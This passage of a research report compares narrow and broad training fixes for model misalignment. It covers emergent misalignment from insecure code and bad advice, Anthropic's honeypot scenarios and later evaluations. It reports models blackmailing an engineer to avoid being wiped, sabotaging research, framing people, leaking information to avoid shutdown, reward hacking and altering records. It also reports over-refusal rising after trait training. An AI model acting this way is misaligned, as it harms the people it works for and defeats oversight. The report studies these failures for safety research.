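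Whether this dataset is a narrow fix is also debatable. If the examples were spread evenly, each fault would have about 240, or a tenth of the data. For a model with only one of the ten faults, the other nine-tenths would act as a broad expansion. Yet the agent knew all ten faults in advance and selected the data by its effect on them, which makes the set closer to ten narrow fixes combined. Its small size doesn't settle the question, because a small dataset can still have broad coverage.

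A more informative test would measure an eleventh fault that the agent had not been asked to correct. If that fault also improved, the model would have learned something more general than the ten corrections. Chen and colleagues did not report such a test for this model, and they caution that their results apply only to the faults they measured. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks, so a developer who applies a small correction set early in training would not know whether later training would undo the fix.

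## Experiments in which narrow training changed behaviour broadly

Training a model to fix some faults can also affect faults that are absent from the training data, because the model may learn something more general than the behaviour in the examples. The best-known experiments on this effect made models much worse. A later experiment at OpenAI tried to use it to improve a model.

### Insecure code and its controls

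In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every response contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reprints one example, in which the code should accept only a company's own web addresses, but a missing backslash lets lookalike addresses through. Another model wrote the responses, so the data was not self-synthesised.

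On subjects unrelated to code, the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell to 47.4%. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

Two controls help explain the effect. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause it. At first sight, models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching did not become broadly misaligned either. The responses in this control were also insecure, but they implied an assistant that was helping with a class rather than one slipping vulnerable code into an unsuspecting user's project.

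Later experiments found some misalignment in the second control. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the teaching data still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. They also gave broadly misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts contained similar cues. The teaching context therefore confined much of the problem to conversations that resembled the training data, but didn't remove it.

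The size of the effect is hard to state as one number. In the usual test, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if its coherence is above 50 and its alignment is below 30. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the resulting rate depends on the judge, the thresholds and the questions, and that some studies use fewer than ten questions. They used 3,202 test items to compare eight open-weight models trained on 13 harmful datasets. Models with the same overall rate could be misaligned in different ways. Control models trained on the same prompts with good responses showed almost no effect, so the harmful responses caused the misalignment, not the prompts or the fine-tuning itself.

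### Bad advice in other subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user queries in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. It also wrote a correct response, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each query. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of response at a time, so the data was self-synthesised in the strictest sense.

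Training on wrong responses in any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, and training on correct responses did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Misalignment was similar across the advice subjects, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for a developer who filters self-synthesised data, since a filter is most likely to miss subtle errors.

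Reinforcement learning had the same effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers and received higher scores for inaccurate ones. It became broadly misaligned in many of the subjects tested, although a score carries much less information than a written response. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

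However, training on good responses is not always harmless. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected chemistry questions from a public forum, with the most upvoted and most downvoted answer to each, all written by people. Training on the downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but training on the upvoted ones also caused some. Forgetting may be part of the reason, since any further fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

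### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why a model trained on one kind of harm becomes harmful in general, when it could learn to cause only that kind. Ordinary training made the model harmful in general. To make it learn only the narrow harm, they added a KL penalty on departures from the original model.

They then compared the two solutions for efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the parameters, and a stable one still fits after a small disturbance. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the general solution was better on both measures. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that the general solution reached a lower loss and had more influence on the model's predictions of pre-training text.

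The two-parameter model from the section on theory illustrates efficiency. Training on the fix alone moved the parameters from a = 0.2 and b = 0 to a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a distance of

√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57

This solution also made the model resist sound evidence. The harmless solution, at a = 0 and b = 1, fits the fix equally well but lies at a distance of

√(0.2² + 1²) ≈ 1.02

The general solution is closer because parameter a affects both situations, and increasing a and b together reaches the target faster than increasing b alone. When the training data fits several rules, efficiency is one reason training settles on a particular one.

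The narrow solution was also fragile, and the misalignment became general again after only a little more training without the penalty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. Among runs that had learned the advice about equally well, none was much better aligned than the others. They tested only one dataset and one model, so a narrower solution may exist that these schedules could not reach.

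Kaczér and colleagues applied a penalty on the narrow training data itself. The penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour and an unrelated arithmetic task. Mixing in random harmless examples let the model learn both, but it reduced misalignment less and made some answers incoherent.

They got the best overall results by choosing the harmless examples more carefully. For each example, they compared the average loss L_mis of several misaligned models with the loss L_al of an aligned one:

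s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

The small constant ε keeps an unusually low L_al from dominating the ranking. If the misaligned model's loss is 1.2 and the aligned model's is 0.8, s is about 0.5. A high score marks an example that an aligned model predicts well and a misaligned one does not, so training on it opposes the general solution directly. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which Kaczér and colleagues removed because they made answers to general questions less coherent.

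### Character or resemblance

The most common explanation for why models learn the general solution is that the narrow training data implies a character. The stories and conversations in pre-training text include many kinds of people, and a response that quietly harms the user is typical of some of them. A model can fit the narrow training data by acting more like such a person in all contexts.

Wang and colleagues looked for this inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that researchers can interpret. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports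 comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. The team also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li and colleagues reject this account. They found that misalignment was strongest on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data, and weakened as the representations became less similar. A model that had switched to an evil character throughout should not show this pattern, and models that were merely told to play one did not. The same content also caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when it was presented as code rather than as advice.

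They also found that different datasets do not always produce the same internal change. In Olmo, an open model, the direction associated with misalignment was similar after training on medical advice and after training on financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical). The directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04), and removing the code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

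These results are strong evidence against a single switch from good to evil, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that a model learns the character its training responses imply. Changing the format of a response may also change what it implies about its author, since a dangerous medical claim reads differently in a reply to a patient than in a line of a computer program. The teaching control also suggests that a character can be tied to a setting.

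### What harmless data can hide

Adding good data often seems to fix the misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model that had become misaligned from insecure code on 200 harmless examples, which fully suppressed the misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), ordinary conversations made up half of each dataset, and only one of six models trained on harmful advice was clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

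To test whether the misalignment had really gone, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. People had written the prompts in these conversations, and GPT-4.1 had written the responses. The team then asked the trained models general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | Test | GPT-4o misaligned | GPT-4.1 misaligned |
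|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | Ordinary questions | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| 20% | Python format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Python format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Models still showed some misalignment when the prompt asked for a Python string, even if only 5% of their training mixture was insecure code. The same was true when training on insecure code was followed by training on 10,000 helpful conversations, far more than the 200 examples that had seemed sufficient.

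A second experiment used recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. After training on a set in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The helpful conversations were what this report calls an overfitted fix. They corrected the model on prompts like those in the chat data, but not on prompts that resembled the harmful data. A developer who uses replay data to limit the effects of a narrow dataset therefore needs to test the model on prompts with cues from that dataset as well as on ordinary conversations.

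### Training on beneficial traits

If a few thousand bad answers can make a model worse in general, good ones might make it better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with RL in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and *corrigibility* (accepting correction and oversight). They also chose twelve domains, such as health, law, engineering and creative writing.

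A language model received a description of one trait and one domain and wrote a realistic conversation that tested the trait. Either the model also wrote criteria for a good response, or the researchers added them. In one conversation, the user wants to publish the assistant's earlier claim about a Crohn's disease treatment but can't find the study the assistant cited. A good response retracts the claim and offers only what the user can check. During RL, the model in training wrote responses and received a score based on such criteria. The responses were therefore self-generated, but Jagadeesh and colleagues do not say which model wrote the prompts.

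These conversations made up 5% of the training mixture, and the rest was ordinary RL data. A baseline model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of compute, but only on ordinary RL data. On new conversations that tested seven of the trained traits, the model trained on this mixture averaged 60.7 out of 100, and the baseline averaged 40.6.

The more important test used 53 evaluations that other researchers and OpenAI teams had built independently, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait model scored better than the baseline on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. Measured abilities did not decline. The model scored 7.1 points above the baseline on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, and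 4.7 points above it on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Two further runs tested whether training on some subjects improved behaviour on others. One left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health and mental health evaluations. The other used only health conversations for the 5%. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. Its average gain was 11.3 points. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, it scored 40.0 for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 13.6 for the baseline. Its gain of 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment could easily have been due to chance.

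A third control used the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. It produced no significant gains on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven.

### How solid the gains are

The trait model improved partly by refusing more often. On the alignment evaluations, it refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On a test of whether users become emotionally reliant on the model, refusals rose from 7% to 40%. In everyday conversations, they rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which probably includes some over-refusal.

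Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that refusals do not explain the result. When they compared only the cases in which neither model refused, the trait model was better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average. The average gain was about 20 points on the seven evaluations that measured the trained traits themselves, and about 6 points on the other 13. The improvement therefore extended beyond the trained traits, but it was smaller there and uneven, with almost no difference on a test of scheming (0.2 points) or a test of deception in the model's written reasoning (−0.3 points).

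Many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot rerun them. Sixteen of the 53 used real usage data from OpenAI's products, which makes it less likely that the model improved only because it recognised a test. It did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. This implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37, roughly three times as large. The reported error bars also cover only variation between test samples, not how much the result would differ if OpenAI repeated the training.

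### Resistance to harmful training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behaviour, first with a prompt that told the model to act as a careless medical adviser. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 39.5 to 14.4, while the trait model's fell from 45.5 to about 33.6. A prompt that asked for careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trait model had not simply become less responsive to prompts.

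They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, much as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The table gives the change in each score, in points.

| Evaluation | Model before RL | Model after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −35 | −31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −30 | −21 |
| General misalignment | −36 | −8 |
| Alignment questions | −46 | −7 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | −27 | −16 |

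Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the trait model's behaviour worsened much less in other areas. Its training had apparently made it easier to learn the bad medical advice alone, or harder to learn to behave badly in general.

The cause is unclear, because this comparison used a model from before RL instead of the ordinary RL baseline, which had equal training. The trait model had also been through a long run of ordinary RL (95% of its mixture), which alone might have made its behaviour harder to change, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. Running the same harmful fine-tuning on that baseline would separate the effect of the trait training from that of ordinary RL.

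### Subject, character and breadth

Training on health conversations alone reduced cheating in code, but this does not necessarily favour narrow fixes, because the health data was narrow only in its subject. It rewarded general conduct and was not meant to correct one identified fault. A narrow fix for reward hacking would have consisted of coding tasks, and a narrow fix for bad medical answers would have aimed at better medical answers. The health set's aim is closer to that of a broad expansion, though it covers only one subject.

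These experiments also don't show that breadth is useless. Jagadeesh and colleagues report average gains of 11.3 points for the health-only model and 9.1 for the multi-domain model, but the two averages cover different sets of evaluations. A fair test would compare the models on the same evaluations and over several training runs.

The best-controlled comparisons kept the prompts fixed and changed how the model was trained to respond. Training on correct and incorrect advice had opposite results, as did training on secure and insecure code written for the same requests. Rewarding beneficial traits worked, but rewarding helpfulness did not. The subject of the advice mattered less, since bad advice about cars did about as much damage as bad advice about health. Resemblance to the training data still matters, as the fishing trip and Python format examples show. The character implied by the training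 data seems to influence which general behaviour a model learns, while resemblance to that data influences where the behaviour appears.

Good character is probably not a single quantity that training can raise. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.11. That is higher than chance would produce, but far too low for a developer to assume that a gain in honesty will also reduce sycophancy.

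In a narrow fix, the manner of a response therefore matters more than it seems to. A few thousand condescending corrections ("as any child knows") might stop the model being sycophantic about capital cities, but might also make it dismissive towards a user who asks for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

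## Experiments that compare both approaches on the same failure

A fair comparison of a narrow fix and a broad expansion would train one model with one fault both ways and give both versions the same tests. The closest published experiment is in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that closely resembled a test it had failed, and separately on conversations in which it advised users. Training on the conversations worked as well on that test as training on the scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. But Anthropic also prepared the responses in the two datasets differently, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in text was due to the change of situation.

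### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

The test consisted of three *honeypot scenarios*, constructed situations that tempt the model to misbehave. In the blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is about to wipe it, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of this, is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. In the other two scenarios, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over all three scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4, a larger model, chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

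Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: alignment training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other abilities might have had a harmful side effect, or alignment training might have left a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was chat conversations without tools, while in the honeypots the model acts through tools such as email. They argue that because alignment training had not covered this setting, the model fell back on its pre-training and continued the prompt as if it were a dramatic story about an AI.

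In a research sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when the AI was named Claude and much more often when it had another name. This would make sense if safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character and the model partly left that character in the honeypots. Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. Misalignment fell slightly and soon levelled off, so this training apparently did not cause the misalignment, but it did little to remove it. Better alignment data reduced misalignment, as did model-written documents and stories about well-behaved AIs, and these improvements lasted through later RL.

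This evidence counts heavily against the idea that the alignment training accidentally rewarded the fault. It counts less against the idea that the fault was a side effect of training for other abilities, because the RL runs used only environments (sets of tasks with a way to score the model's attempts) that targeted harmlessness. Fixing the fault also doesn't prove what caused it. The most direct test would be to repeat Claude 4's training with tool use added and nothing else changed. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test, though their later experiment with unused tools comes close.

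### Training on scenarios close to the test

For the narrow fix, Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots. In each, the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work. The model then responded to these scenarios, which made the data self-synthesised, and a judge model kept only the transcripts in which the assistant avoided the unethical option.

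Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered misalignment only from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed an assistant resisting a very similar temptation. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RL was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

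The weak result may be partly due to how little the responses differed from what the model already wrote. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives to a response y, the average training signal from an unfiltered sample of its own responses is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. At the first training step, the whole average effect therefore comes from what the filter removes. If the training scenarios tempted Sonnet 4 about as often as the test did, the filter removed only about a fifth of the transcripts, and the rest showed the model's usual behaviour.

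The judge also checked only whether the assistant took the opportunity to misbehave. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that when the generator had been instructed to act harmfully, its synthetic tool-use data still caused misalignment after the harmful actions were removed. The choice and order of tool calls may have passed on the tendency. Anthropic did not instruct Sonnet 4 to misbehave, so the two cases are only loosely comparable. But even without such instructions, the amount of misalignment depended on which model had generated the data.

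Kutasov and colleagues then changed the responses by adding hidden instructions to the system prompt while the model generated them, and deleting the instructions before training. In the most effective version, the instructions were to oppose deception, admit uncertainty, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. This is a form of self-distillation, with the instructed model as the teacher. Misalignment fell to about 3%.

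In a sample transcript without the hidden instructions, an AI that diagnoses boat damage spends most of its response on its goals and its rival, then takes only a couple of sentences to refuse to sabotage the rival. In another with the instructions, an AI in a similar position says that changing the performance data would falsify records, calls the measure of performance unfair and looks for a proper way to object. Both AIs behave well, but the second explains much more of the reasoning behind its decision. Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's private reasoning, so all of this was in the visible response.

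The number of examples does not explain the improvement. Repeating some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results. Increasing the dataset with the best hidden instructions to about 85 million tokens lowered misalignment further, to about 1%.

They also tried the reverse, inserting an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training. This reduced misalignment more, probably because such an instruction makes a good response less likely, so the model's parameters must move further to reproduce it.

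### Advice to users who face a dilemma

In the other dataset, called "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. The assistant has no tools and takes no action itself.

In a randomly chosen example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defences. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the delay. The assistant declines to name a number because the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It suggests letting easily reversed measures run automatically and immediately, requiring human approval for the riskiest ones, and giving staff faster ways to decide.

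Training on only 3 million tokens of such conversations matched the result of training on the 85 million tokens of honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues' introduction gives the resulting misalignment rate as zero, but their later comparisons imply it was about 1%.

In the blackmail scenario, the trained model considered using the affair but rejected this as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. It also rejected telling management about the affair, which it called gossip unrelated to the decision, and accepted the wipe as a legitimate company decision. Before training, models that chose blackmail often recognised the ethical problem but put their goal first.

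The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a wider test, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues say that training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on this assessment, so in this report's terms the narrow fix overfitted. The released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such honeypots, also behaved worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from them. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in some office and sales scenarios.

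### How Anthropic produced the advice

The data came from a six-step process based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave:

1. **Divide the constitution.** Each section becomes the basis for different prompts.
2. **Invent scenarios.** In each, a user needs help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
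3. **Draft the prompt.** Claude writes the user's message and any system prompt.
4. **Rewrite the prompt.** Claude makes it more realistic. Users in the drafts often introduced themselves by name, for instance, or gave more background than a real person would.
5. **Respond.** Claude responds with a hidden system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. **Rewrite the response.** A new instance of Claude reads the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

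Sonnet 4 did this work because Opus 4, though more capable, was more prone to the fault. Sonnet 4 was also the model being trained, so the data was self-synthesised in the strictest sense.

Kutasov and colleagues then left out one step at a time. When they didn't rewrite the prompts, misalignment was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the result for the full process. When they didn't rewrite the responses, it was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. The same kind of advice conversations therefore did very little without rewritten responses, even though a hidden prompt had already encouraged the model to follow the constitution.

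### What the 28-fold saving measures

The 3-million-token and 85-million-token datasets differ in both the kind of situation they cover and the treatment of the responses. The table groups the misalignment rates by these two factors, with a dash where Kutasov and colleagues report no result.

| Treatment of responses | Honeypots | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 15% (30M tokens) | – |
| Hidden instructions, no rewriting | about 3% (30M) or 1% (85M) | 19% (about 3M) |
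| Hidden instructions and rewriting | – | about 1% (3M) |

Only the middle row includes both datasets. The honeypots did far better there, but with at least ten times as many tokens. The most important missing result is for 3 million tokens of honeypots with rewritten responses. If these also lowered misalignment to 1%, the reduction in tokens would be due entirely to rewriting. If they left it at 10%, moving to distant situations would have contributed substantially.

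The table is less certain because Anthropic's two accounts differ. In the shorter one, the improvement from 15% to 3% came from rewriting the responses, but in the longer one the model wrote new responses under hidden instructions. If Anthropic did rewrite the responses, the two datasets were closer in quality than they appear in the table.

The same problem affects the wider audit. The advice may have done better there because it covered situations unlike the honeypots, or because its responses contained more careful reasoning. The experiment shows that a model can stop misbehaving in the honeypots without training on anything that looks like them, but it doesn't show that training on distant situations is more effective per token than training on close ones.

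The figure of 28 also counts only training tokens. Anthropic's process generates three responses for each one it keeps: one used to improve the prompt, a second to the improved prompt, and the rewritten version. A developer who pays for every generated token would therefore save less than the figure suggests.

The advice dataset counts as a broad expansion because its situations are unlike the fault, but the developers still used the fault to choose its content. In a more detailed description, Kutasov and colleagues explain that Claude first received a summary of the fault, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. It then listed principles from the constitution that seemed relevant and wrote scenarios to test them. The power grid example concerns how far an automated system should act without human approval, which is close to the principle that the blackmailing model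 violates, even though the scenario looks nothing like blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues also do not discuss whether either dataset causes over-refusal or loss of ability. In the power grid example, the user asked for a number and did not get one. Withholding it is defensible there, but a model trained on thousands of such examples might also decline to recommend a limit for an office spam filter.

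### Tools the model never needs

Another of Anthropic's experiments gives cleaner evidence about coverage. The original RL environments for harmlessness covered many topics, but most were a harmful request or jailbreak attempt with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's messages and added descriptions of tools the model could use. They also made the system prompts longer and more varied, with some describing a situation that supposedly made the harmful request acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present.

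Kutasov and colleagues started from an early version of Sonnet 4 and compared several mixtures of these environments. Scores on the honeypots improved faster during training when the mixture included the expanded environments. They call the gain small but significant in their results section, but say in their introduction that this training "substantially reduced" the fault.

The result supports their explanation of the failure. When every harmful request in the training data appears in a plain chat, a model can learn to treat the absence of tools as a surface cue for refusing. It may then behave worse when a list of tools is present. Adding tools that the model never needs breaks the link between the absence of tools and refusal.

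The user's requests stayed the same and the model wrote its own responses, so no rewriting step could explain the gain. However, the reported gain combines the effects of the tools and the new system prompts. Some of those prompts also made the requests harder to refuse, so the new environments may have been more difficult as well as more varied.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes between adding new types of decision and adding new contexts for the same decision. The tool experiment added only new contexts, since the model still had to decide whether to help with a harmful request. The advice data added a new type of decision, in which the model had to weigh someone else's options. The advice data produced a much larger gain, which might be because new types of decision help more, or because the advice experiment also used rewritten responses and a different training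 method.

### Replications and related experiments

LASR Callum, a non-profit group, applied the advice recipe to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Claude models wrote the advice data, so it was teacher-generated. Each training set had about 1.5 million tokens of advice and replay data from Tülu 3, and the group varied only the share of advice.

| Share of advice | Agentic misalignment | ODCV-Bench |
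|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65.5% | 37.2% |
| 10% | 38.7% | 24.7% |
| 20% | 25.3% | 19.2% |
| 40% | 19.5% | 15.4% |

ODCV-Bench is a separate set of agent scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The replication indicates that the original result was not peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's training system, and even the largest share of advice was only about 600,000 tokens. The group did not train a version on replay data alone, so some of the drop may come from further fine-tuning of any kind. That is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because results improved steadily as advice replaced replay data. The results are preliminary and come from single training runs. They include no honeypot data, so they repeat only the advice half of Anthropic's comparison.

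Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, separated the values in the data from its format. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, some of them advice conversations and others stories about AI characters. It wrote a matching set based on a handbook about careful work that contained no values. The two sets had the same number of tokens (45 million) and similar variety. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) on each set, as in A3, and could then subtract one from the other:

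W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

Here W is one of the original model's weight matrices, C marks the constitution set and K marks the control set. The subtraction removes changes that both sets cause, such as a shift in style, and α scales the remaining change.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, so a teacher model again generated the data. In scenarios where the model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown, training on the constitution set almost eliminated leaking. Training on the control set, which contained varied synthetic data without the constitution's values, made the model easier to jailbreak. The two sets had nearly the same volume, format and variety, so the values must have made the difference.

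Lowet and Kurzeja also measured drawbacks that Kutasov and colleagues do not discuss. Relative to the control, refusals of harmless requests rose by roughly 10 to 18 percentage points, and scores for coding and tool use fell. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Benefits in three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable. These results come from small models trained on a teacher's data, so the same drawbacks may not appear when a large model trains on its own advice.

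*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that reasons matter more than actions. It compares RL that rewards moral reasoning with RL that rewards actions, and tests the models with persona attacks, which push a model into another character. In agent scenarios, these attacks worsened an untrained 27B model's ethical score by 0.162 on average, compared with only 0.031 after training on moral reasoning. This was a large improvement, but training on actions did about as well. Training on moral reasoning also lowered accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, from 78.0% to 66.5%.

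Repeating Anthropic's test on newer models is becoming less useful. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four current models and found no harmful actions in 48 attempts. The paper attributes this to developers' training, since the scenarios have long been public, and recommends harder, less public ones. This objection does not affect the original experiment, because Anthropic had pre-trained Sonnet 4 before it published the scenarios. Other scenarios still reveal problems, and a later Anthropic study describes AI agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

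### Specific problems and wider faults

Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on the cases that matter when the problem is narrow, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak. They treated blackmail differently because they saw it as a symptom of a much broader failure, and training on similar scenarios would probably leave that failure in place. Such training also makes the remaining problem harder to find, because it lowers the test score without reducing misalignment elsewhere.

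This boundary is a judgement that their experiments did not test, since none of them involved fixing a single jailbreak. Lowet and Kurzeja's first attempt offers some support. They trained on harmful requests that a model had resisted and jailbreaks that had succeeded, and found that the resulting defences generalised poorly to unseen jailbreaks. They give no figures, but the result is consistent with treating one jailbreak as a narrow problem and weakness to jailbreaks in general as a broad one.

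The boundary is hard to apply because a developer usually finds a fault through a single example. Blackmail over an affair could have looked like a narrow problem too. Before choosing a dataset, the developer can use a search like A3's to try to trigger the same fault with other kinds of query and see how far it extends. If the model blackmails Kyle but behaves well when it could sabotage research or frame a colleague, a narrow fix is reasonable. Sonnet 4 misbehaved across the wider set of tests, so Anthropic had good reason to look for a more general fix.

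## Experiments with large synthetic document sets

A general fix can use documents instead of conversations. In *synthetic document training*, a model trains on model-written articles, memos or stories about how it should behave. It learns from them the same way it learned from its pre-training text. Developers often do this in *midtraining*, a stage between pre-training and the first training on example conversations. Synthetic document training is the broadest form of expansion because the documents can explain every principle a developer has written down without showing the fault.

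*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) follows a typical recipe, starting from a description of a fictional world and 11 key facts about it. For each fact, a model lists 75 types of document, then 40 ideas for each type, and then writes between one and ten documents for each idea. That makes 33,000 ideas and, at an average of 5.5 documents each, about 180,000 documents. The documents vary mostly in setting and format, since each one starts from one of the same 11 facts.

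### The cheese experiment

A set of demonstrations usually fits several rules, a problem called underspecification. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training the model on documents that discuss its *model spec*, the developer's written account of how it should behave, before training it on demonstrations.

In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which the assistant expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. A model could learn from these to prefer whatever is affordable, to prefer whatever is American, or only to like certain cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs containing the same tastes, one explaining them by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the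 same cheese conversations.

The two copies learned different values. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the pro-American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Across four training runs, documents and conversations together had a larger effect than documents alone.

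Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models with a stricter measure. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American by themselves, in which case the cheese conversations would have contributed nothing. To isolate the joint effect, they calculated

T₁₁ − T₀₁ − T₁₀ + T₀₀

where T is the strength of the value. The first subscript is 1 if the model trained on the documents, and the second is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. Suppose a model makes the pro-American choice 50% of the time with neither, 60% with the documents alone, 50% with the conversations alone and 75% with both. The joint effect is 75 − 50 − 60 + 50 = 15 points.

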